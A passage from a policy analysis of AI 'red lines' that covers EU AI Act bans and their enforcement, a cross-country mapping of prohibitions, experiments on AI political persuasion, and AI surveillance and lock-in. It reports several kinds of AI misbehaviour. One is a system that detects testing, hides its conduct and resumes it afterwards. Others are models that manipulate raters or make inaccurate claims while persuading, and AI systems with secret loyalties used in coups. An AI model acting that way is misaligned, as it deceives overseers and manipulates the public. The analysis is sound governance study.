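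The campaign found sympathetic governments. On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, the Dutch government published a statement in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same month, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, pressed for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). A red line on capabilities would need testing, though testing is not itself a prohibition.

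The main obstacle is the United States. President Trump told the General Assembly his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States is also hosting the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, the last event on the Athens participants' calendar for 2026.

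The UN's timetable now extends well past the deadline. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The article does not mention a list of prohibitions or surveillance.

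Autonomous weapons have a more developed diplomatic process than the other domains, but even there progress is slow. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that he wanted a legally binding ban by the following year. A year later, ministers and UN officials at a forum were still asking states to begin negotiating one in November 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). The forum's sponsors included the institute, which had organised the pause letter, and the UN human rights office. A safety group and a human-rights body were therefore working for the same use ban, which is stronger evidence of a coalition than two names on the Call.

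Most Athens participants had not expected a treaty soon. They preferred to add red lines gradually to procurement rules, financing terms and industry regulations, and to draft model laws that countries could adapt. Schwab and colleagues, one of whom works at The Future Society, similarly argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

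## Whether Europe's banned practices set a precedent for frontier limits

The case for treating bans on AI uses as a precedent for frontier limits is that they make prohibition a normal way to regulate AI, give drafters wording to copy, create regulators, and encourage other countries to follow. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists the EU's banned practices, is a good test of these claims because since 2024 the EU has both amended the list and begun to enforce it.

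### Adding to the list

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which contains the amendments, also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

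So lawmakers with a list of bans will add to it, at least when the harm is visible and governments have no use for the product. They were less eager to regulate products that governments use. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same law delayed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as police biometrics and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

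The Commission must also review Article 5 every year, and its first review hints at how a proposal for a frontier red line would fare. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two tests for a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not already cover, and a gap must remain once all other EU law is taken into account.

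One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. This was the closest any government came to a safety group's proposal. The Commission answered that existing laws on cybersecurity and computer crime seemed to cover the risk, and put the idea on a list for monitoring. Most governments wanted no new bans yet because they had no experience enforcing the current ones. In a public consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed additions.

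The Commission also examined 3,791 reports of AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It set aside hypothetical risks and analysed only cases in which damage had occurred or was reasonably likely. Sexual deepfakes were easy to find this way. But a frontier red line is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, so a search of past incidents will rarely turn up evidence to support such a limit.

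Campaigners for wider use bans face a similar problem. Several respondents asked the EU to ban emotion recognition in migration control, where it counts as high-risk. The European Commission saw no immediate need, since nobody had shown that the high-risk rules were inadequate. But those rules had not started to apply, and the Omnibus has delayed them until December 2027, so nobody can gather that evidence before then.

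Parliament and the governments are free to ignore the review, because only new legislation can change Article 5. They agreed on the two new bans on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, about two weeks before the Commission published its finding that the law had a gap there. Political pressure can therefore get a ban onto the list faster than the official procedure can. The safety groups would find this route difficult because they would need such pressure before the harm occurs.

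### Wording that reaches into the design of a system

The wording of the new bans gives the precedent argument stronger support. A user breaks them only by using an AI system to make the forbidden material. A company that releases a system can break them without that purpose, if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not built in adequate safeguards.

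A hypothetical company sells an image generator for advertising. A tester uploads photographs of a consenting colleague, claims that they show a stranger, and asks the system to undress her. It does so in forty of a hundred attempts. The company never intended this, but it has probably released a prohibited system. The regulator can act before there is a victim, which it could not do if the ban applied only to users.

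The law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list possible safeguards, such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

| | Ban on live face recognition, 2024 | Bans on sexual images, 2026 | Typical frontier red line |
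|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Police | Developers and users | Developers |
| What breaks the rule | Using the system | Releasing it for this purpose or without adequate safeguards, or using it for this purpose | Building or releasing a model with the capability |
| May a developer build the capability? | Yes | Yes | No, or only under strict conditions |
| Can a regulator test before release? | No | Yes | Yes, if the model already exists |

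If this clause covered usable instructions for a biological weapon instead of sexual images, it would be close to a frontier red line on release. It would not support a red line on building a model that could produce those instructions, because, according to the recitals, the prohibition should not prevent developers from developing the technical capability.

Two other phrases would cause trouble. The forbidden result must be "reproducible", which suits an image generator that produces it in forty tests out of a hundred. A model that tries to copy itself to another computer once in a million runs might escape the ban, even though one success could be enough to cause serious harm. The result must also be possible without "significant technical modification". When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can retrain it to stop refusing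 harmful requests. If a court considered retraining a significant modification, the developer would not be responsible for what the altered model did. Lawmakers may accept that gap for sexual images, but it would be much more dangerous for weapons.

The Omnibus solves one problem that any frontier red line will also have. Testers cannot check whether a system makes child abuse material without trying to make some, so its recitals allow such attempts in legitimate evaluations. Researchers who test a model for weapons knowledge would need similar protection.

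These bans move from restricting uses towards restricting capabilities, but they may draw little on the older bans. The European Commission concluded that the existing prohibitions on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities did not cover sexual deepfakes, so lawmakers had to write new clauses. Developers of general-purpose models already use refusal training, filters and misuse monitoring against dangerous requests, so the drafters seem to have borrowed at least as much from model safety as from Article 5.

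The EU's closest equivalent to a frontier red line is a commitment in its code of practice for general-purpose models not to proceed when the risk of losing control is unacceptable. Schwab and colleagues count this commitment among the EU's prohibitions, but it also originated outside the bans in Article 5. The code helps developers comply with the Act's separate duties for models.

### Who enforces the bans

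Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but for most of that time few authorities have been in place to enforce it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as the start of enforcement powers, whereas the Commission's review gives August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect in 2025 and its chapter on market surveillance in 2026. Governments had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, yet in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

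Enforcement has begun on a small scale. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for banned practices in September 2026 (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). It inspected telemarketing, among other sectors, perhaps because call centres can use software that infers employees' emotions. No fine under Article 5 is known anywhere in the EU.

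Fines may not deter the smallest offenders. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for breaking a ban is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, rather than the higher. An app maker with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), they cover both the duties for general-purpose models and the banned practices. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But the unit that evaluates models had just 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan,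 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

Lawmakers created the AI Office because of the model rules, and the Omnibus then expanded its responsibility for the bans. With some exceptions, it now has sole authority over AI systems made by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore handles the case if a leading AI company's chatbot makes prohibited sexual images, but national authorities handle others, such as police illegally scanning faces in a public square.

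In Europe, an office set up for advanced models is becoming an enforcer of use bans, which is the reverse of the claim that use bans build regulators for frontier AI. Many of the national authorities that the bans depend on were late. Rights groups gain from the office's new role when the offender is a large AI company, but much less when it is a police force.

Early enforcement also points towards frontier AI. In October 2026, Euronews reported on incidents at AI laboratories in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Denmark had already finished inspecting for banned practices, so "first" fits the AI Office better than it fits the Act as a whole.

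### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019, before the EU adopted the AI Act, although the Future of Privacy Forum calls the Act the first law in the world to draw red lines for AI. Berkeley, Cambridge and Boston followed San Francisco, so use bans can spread among similar governments. The mapping that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026 bears on whether these bans have also spread across borders and brought frontier limits with them.

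Five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, looking for provisions on general-purpose AI. They counted a technology-neutral rule only if its text identified a harm specific to such AI and expressly covered AI-generated material or conduct. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern uses, 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern harmful results. The prohibitions on uses are more often binding, and about half of them name a way to detect breaches, compared with two fifths of those on capabilities.

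Use bans and capability bans mostly don't appear together, although they should if the first led to the second. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan have the most prohibitions on uses, whereas the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India have 19 of the 24 prohibitions on capabilities. The EU phrases 28 of its 29 prohibitions with "shall not", while the Emirates, Australia and India rely on "should".

The capability prohibitions do not offer a model to copy either, because they lack thresholds and governments describe even the same danger in incompatible ways. On loss of control, for example, Emirati ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working off-switch. India's guidelines say that a human should approve critical actions. The EU's code sets out when the developer should stop.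 If a negotiator proposed any one of these as a common rule, the other three would not already comply with it.

Few prohibitions address the worst dangers. The mapping contains one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities, though it leaves out defence and national security, where others may exist. Much of the binding law falls outside the Global Call's priorities. The six domains that emerged from its workshops cover 43% of the prohibitions, compared with 54% for the Athens Roundtable's list, which includes human rights and justice. The Global Call's domains leave out eight Article 5 prohibitions, including those on face scraping, live biometric identification and inferring people's political opinions. Schwab and colleagues call these eight the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

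Caio Machado, one of the five, works at The Future Society, which co-leads the Global Call. The five also thank both of the campaign's lead organisers for their help. The paper's conclusion that governments urgently need an international consensus suits the campaign, but its finding about the six domains does not, because the campaign's experts converged on a list that omits the best-established bans. Organisers who want to argue from precedent therefore have a reason to put surveillance back on the list.

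Bills modelled on the EU's approach have also made slow progress. Chile's AI bill, which one Chilean expert described as closely modelled on the AI Act, has been before the legislature since 2024. Universities, companies and civil society all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil's bill has been pending for more than three years. Governments that have borrowed from the Act have usually taken its category of high-risk systems. In the sample, only South Korea has taken up the Act's category of general-purpose models.

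European rules could still spread through companies. Schwab and colleagues compare two arguments about this. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. If Iradukunda is right, frontier rules spread more easily than use bans do. A law that restricts cameras in Paris doesn't affect a police force in Nairobi, but that force may receive the same safer model. The new bans on sexual images could spread in the same way where developers comply by retraining their models.

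### Older law as another explanation

Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern of bans to the criminal law and online-safety regulation that countries already had, and do not appeal to precedent. The Omnibus fits this explanation well. Its ban on child abuse material takes its definition from a 2011 directive, and the recitals present both new bans as consistent with existing European criminal law.

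But older law can also prevent a ban. The Commission declined to act on the malware proposal because criminal and cybersecurity law already covered the danger. A ban is probably easiest to pass where older law condemns the harm but does not apply to the company whose AI system causes it. Nearly every country punishes hacking and the making of biological weapons, yet the mapping found almost no AI prohibitions on either. Lawmakers may have assumed, like the Commission, that existing law was enough. If so, a useful argument for safety groups would be the narrow one that punishing the person who makes a weapon does nothing about the developer whose model taught them how. Loss of control is harder to ban because there is no older offence to extend.

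The European record does not show which of the two explanations is right. The EU adopted its use bans and its model rules in one law, so neither could serve as a precedent for the other. Laws elsewhere suggest that a jurisdiction can regulate frontier models without a list of banned uses. South Korea imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models above a computing threshold, although its prohibitions tend to restrict activities rather than ban them. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 set duties concerning catastrophic risk for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the state had nothing comparable to Article 5. Several Californian cities had banned official use of face recognition, but those bans are unlikely to have been a source for the state law. The South Korean and Californian laws impose duties without prohibiting any capability, so they are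 evidence about frontier regulation in general more than about red lines.

### Bans with exceptions

Some rights advocates worry that a weak ban sets a worse precedent than no ban. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, studied how organisations had won AI red lines, mostly against face recognition. It found few successes in legislation and many exemptions. American city bans made exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, or information that officials received unintentionally. ARTICLE 19 warned that such exemptions "can swallow any rule" and that a permissive law can encourage and legitimise the technology it regulates. Some cities later reversed their bans.

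The AI Act's exceptions for police and its exclusion of national security raise the same worry, and similar exceptions to frontier limits could do more damage. A government that lets police use face recognition to search for a kidnapped child can at least order them to switch the cameras off afterwards. But if it lets a laboratory build a model capable of designing a pathogen, even for defence research only, a spy or disgruntled employee could copy the model, so the exception would have to require very good security.

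Bans with exceptions, however, often come with supervision. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the mapping, 27 name no means of detecting a breach, a much higher share than among conditional ones. According to Schwab and colleagues, this is because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. Even so, 56% of all the prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach, and only about eight of the 127 name a monitor other than the organisation that must comply.

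ARTICLE 19 also considers partial victories that might lead to a ban. A moratorium can give campaigners time to show what a technology does to people, and a court ruling against one deployment can build support for a law against all such deployments. Some technology companies stopped selling face recognition to American police and said they were waiting for Congress to regulate it, but by 2024 Congress had not done so. ARTICLE 19 also warns that in some countries, campaigners who demand a complete ban can lose their influence over the rules. It only briefly mentions calls to ban the development of large language models, which it describes as "relatively less mature" than the campaigns on biometrics.

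Its advice on exemptions would suit either agenda. It recommends that campaigners insist that anyone seeking an exemption prove the exemption is necessary and that less intrusive methods would not work. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety would place a similar burden of proof on frontier developers.

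## Bans on manipulative AI and the prospect of superhuman persuasion

The two agendas come closest on manipulation, so this is where a use ban is most likely to prepare the way for a frontier red line, if one can anywhere. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models lists manipulation as a risk alongside weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Rights groups want to protect people from systems that exploit their weaknesses. Safety researchers also fear that an AI system with aims of its own could persuade the people who audit it to make a bad decision.

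### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. The European Commission explained both bans in guidelines published in February 2025. The guidelines are non-binding, and authorities must still judge each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines.

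The ban in 5(1)(a) applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. A manipulative one might exploit a cognitive bias, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to use such a technique. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rated its answers earned it better ratings. The ban in 5(1)(b) instead requires the system to exploit a vulnerability. Heavy debt or migration status can count, but loneliness does not, because it can affect anyone. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under 5(1)(a).

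The system must also materially distort behaviour or have that as its objective. The Commission draws here on EU consumer law, under which an authority must show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, but not that it did. Under Article 5(1)(a), the distortion must come from appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission distinguishes this from lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the aim, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Article 5(1)(b) does not require such impairment, since the people it protects are already less able to defend themselves.

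Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A regulator can therefore act before anyone is harmed, but it must show how the technique could plausibly lead to the decision and the decision to the harm.

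Two of the Commission's own examples show how much depends on the last element.

| Element | Well-being chatbot | Quit-smoking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Exploits users' individual vulnerabilities | Uses subliminal messages |
| Distorted behaviour | Some users exercise to excess, without rest or water | Users give up smoking |
| Impaired decision | Users follow advice they would otherwise not have acted on | Arguable, since the messages work below awareness |
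| Significant harm | A heart attack or other serious illness is reasonably likely | Temporary discomfort, which better health outweighs |
| Result | Banned | Not banned |

The ban applies to the well-being chatbot even though its developer wanted to promote a healthy lifestyle, because the developer took no adequate steps to prevent a foreseeable harm. The quit-smoking chatbot uses a more obviously manipulative technique but is not banned, because it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

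Another of the Commission's examples, which resembles the concerns of AI safety groups, is an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being tested, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique that may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely, and calls it particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight. Such a system would also defeat the tests that most frontier red lines depend on. So, at least on paper, a ban written to protect personal autonomy already covers one form of loss of control over AI, although no authority is known to have used it that way.

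### Manipulation in the rules for frontier models

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Developers who sign the code must assess this risk and keep it acceptable, but the code does not ban persuasive models.

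In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the new capability level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that would likely cause severe harm, though the definition doesn't quantify "substantially".

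OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction five months earlier. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories. A model rated "critical", the highest level, could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, which do not include persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

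OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he did not think this excused OpenAI.

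OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this document to meet legal requirements, including the EU code and a Californian law, and still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Newness alone doesn't explain the missing tiers, since OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

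The EU's code for advanced models, rather than the ban in Article 5, thus seems to have put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks after the company had dropped it. OpenAI has also chosen to police manipulation mostly after release, which is how authorities enforce most bans on AI uses.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

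The conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the model's effect remained a month later. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a model's size is a poor guide to its persuasiveness.

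Tailoring arguments to the individual, which critics of political advertising have long feared, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction. Moral appeals and sympathetic listening were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in its persuasive effect.

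Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the figure for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

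The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims runs short of true ones.

A similar experiment, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after roughly six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. That is less than half the average shift on issues, perhaps because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies.

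### Models against expert humans

None of this showed whether AI could persuade people better than a skilled human could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that in four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants chatted by text with either a human or an AI model, without being told which. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The table shows how far each group of humans moved participants' opinions on British policy issues, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

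| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

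The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' deficit relative to AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual, coached or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

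AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the coached debaters' speed and length. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the debaters. Across humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

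Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a persuasive model is not necessarily unreliable.

The advantage also held for a small decision about money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

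Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments paid strangers to chat by text for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time. A trusted friend, or a canvasser at the door, might also be more persuasive than the humans in the table. Still, the findings show that models available in 2025 and early 2026 were already more persuasive in writing than any group of experts the researchers recruited.

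According to *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its university partners carried out the *Science* study, and AISI also supported the later experiments. It also tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A body that governments created because of the safety agenda is therefore producing the best evidence on a harm that rights groups want banned.

### Whether the legal test can supply a threshold

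A frontier red line on persuasion would need a numerical threshold, or at least a test that a model can pass or fail, and Article 5 provides neither. Its borrowed benchmark, the average consumer, is expressly not a statistical test in EU law, so a system doesn't have to sway a set percentage of people before the distortion becomes material. Significant harm depends on what the system persuades people to do, which testers can't determine from the model. The same skill that raised money for Save the Children could be used to sell a fraudulent investment.

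The experiments also measure how far opinions move, whereas the legal test is whether the means of persuasion were fair. A debater who changes someone's mind with true and relevant evidence has not impaired that person's judgment, and neither has a model that does the same with four times as much evidence. Deception is the closest link between the two approaches, since testers can count false claims. But a limit on false claims would restrain only dishonest models, and an accurate model might move opinion just as far.

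The obvious alternative is to measure persuasion against expert human performance. One example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does this. It would forbid deploying systems that persuade better than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. The models of 2026 meet the first condition in text conversations. The second condition again raises the legal question of what counts as manipulation.

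Human performance is also an awkward limit for a model, because the same models exceeded it at full speed but only matched the coached debaters at human speed. A regulator could therefore enforce the limit by capping the length and pace of replies, which would regulate the product rather than the model. That might be a practical safeguard for political chatbots, but it would make the same systems much less useful for ordinary work, and anyone with a copy of the model could remove the cap.

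A persuasive model can also be too small for the code's duties to apply. In the *Science* study, a model with eight billion parameters became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o once a second model picked the best of at least twelve draft replies. Its training used about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the code would not normally cover it. The danger is slightly smaller than this result suggests, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, though somebody could presumably train a smaller one for that job.

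Article 5 has the wider scope because it applies to every AI system on the EU market, whatever its size, including those released free under an open-source licence. It can therefore reach a small model built for fraud that frontier rules would miss. The code can make a large developer examine a model's persuasive power before anyone has a harmful purpose for it. The two complement each other, though neither developed from the other.

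The experiments could also help with enforcement. A regulator who must show that a chatbot is likely to distort behaviour could randomly assign volunteers to talk with it or with a neutral version, then compare their decisions. This would provide evidence of the chatbot's effect on the average person in a group, which is the standard the Commission usually accepts. It would not prove that the chatbot changed any particular person's mind.

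### Lawful political persuasion

Suppose a political party runs a chatbot that texts voters before an election. The chatbot says that it is an AI, names the party and makes only accurate claims. Under the Commission's guidelines this is persuasion, and Article 5 does not prohibit it, however many votes it changes. Disclosing that it is an AI would probably make the chatbot little less persuasive, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that such labels did not reduce the persuasive effect of messages.

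If a third of its claims were false because the party had told it to use as many facts as possible, the party might be using a deceptive technique. The Commission excuses incidental errors when a developer has warned users and built in safeguards, but not if the system is meant for or used in sensitive settings, which the Commission says include elections. Voters who cannot spot the errors may well be less able to make an informed decision. The case would probably still fail to show the required harm, because a changed vote is not a physical, psychological, financial or economic injury, and the Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can accompany those injuries.

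The EU's separate regulation on political advertising limits how campaigns target people online. It requires consent for the use of personal data and forbids profiling based on sensitive traits. Personalisation added so little in the experiments that a campaign could obey these limits and remain almost as persuasive.

The code of practice comes closer, because its definition of harmful manipulation includes persuasion of large populations. But it binds the developer who signs it, not the party, and a developer could reasonably conclude, as many people would, that honest campaigning is not a distortion. A red line on persuasion itself would also stop a small charity or a public-health agency from using the same tool, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap advocacy could help such groups compete with richer rivals.

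They also warn that even when every claim is true and every campaign has the same tools, the companies that build the models can tilt a political contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. OpenAI's restriction on campaigning and lobbying is the most direct limit on lawful political persuasion among these rules. It is a use ban, but the company wrote it, enforces it and can withdraw it.

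## The argument that AI surveillance is itself a catastrophic risk

Rights groups oppose mass surveillance because it violates privacy and frightens people out of speaking or protesting. Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe oppose it because they think AI surveillance could make authoritarian rule so hard to reverse that it might last indefinitely, an outcome known as lock-in. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), from 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers in reducing global risks, says this could be as bad as extinction or worse. If so, a surveillance ban belongs to the safety agenda as much as to the rights agenda.

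### How AI could make authoritarian rule last

The argument starts from the fact that AI makes mass surveillance cheaper. If a government recorded two hours of talk a day from each of a city's million residents, it would need 250,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to all of it, but AI can transcribe and search the recordings cheaply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the US government could probably record all public conversations without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then infer the loyalties of many or most citizens from them.

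Repression also depends on informants, police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei argues that this limits how brutal today's autocracies can be, and that governments with powerful AI would no longer face that limit. He imagines armed drones following every citizen.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about democracies. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup. None of these scenarios requires mass surveillance, so a surveillance ban would not prevent them. The paper recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the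 strongest systems among several institutions.

Surveillance matters more once a regime is in power, because the regime can use it to stop opposition before it organises. According to Amodei, a powerful AI could list people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so, and find disloyal groups before they grow.

Such rule might then no longer end in the usual ways, which 80,000 Hours lists as defeat by other states, resistance at home, and the death or departure of a leader. 80,000 Hours does not assess surveillance bans, but its account suggests where a ban would help.

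| How such rule has ended | How AI might prevent it | What a surveillance ban would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by other states | A decisive lead in weapons, cyberattacks and strategy | Very little |
| Resistance at home | Early detection of dissent, and weapons that never refuse orders | Make detection harder, but leave the weapons |
| Death or departure of a leader | An AI system that keeps pursuing the leader's goals | Very little, unless the system relies on surveillance |

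A surveillance ban is therefore only a partial defence against lock-in. The other dangers in the table come mostly from very capable models, which frontier red lines could restrict. If safety groups come to support a surveillance ban because of this argument, rights groups should also have a reason to support limits on frontier AI.

### Two estimates of the risk

For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about a 0.3% chance of entrenchment. If the chance of success were 25%, the result would be about 1.6%.

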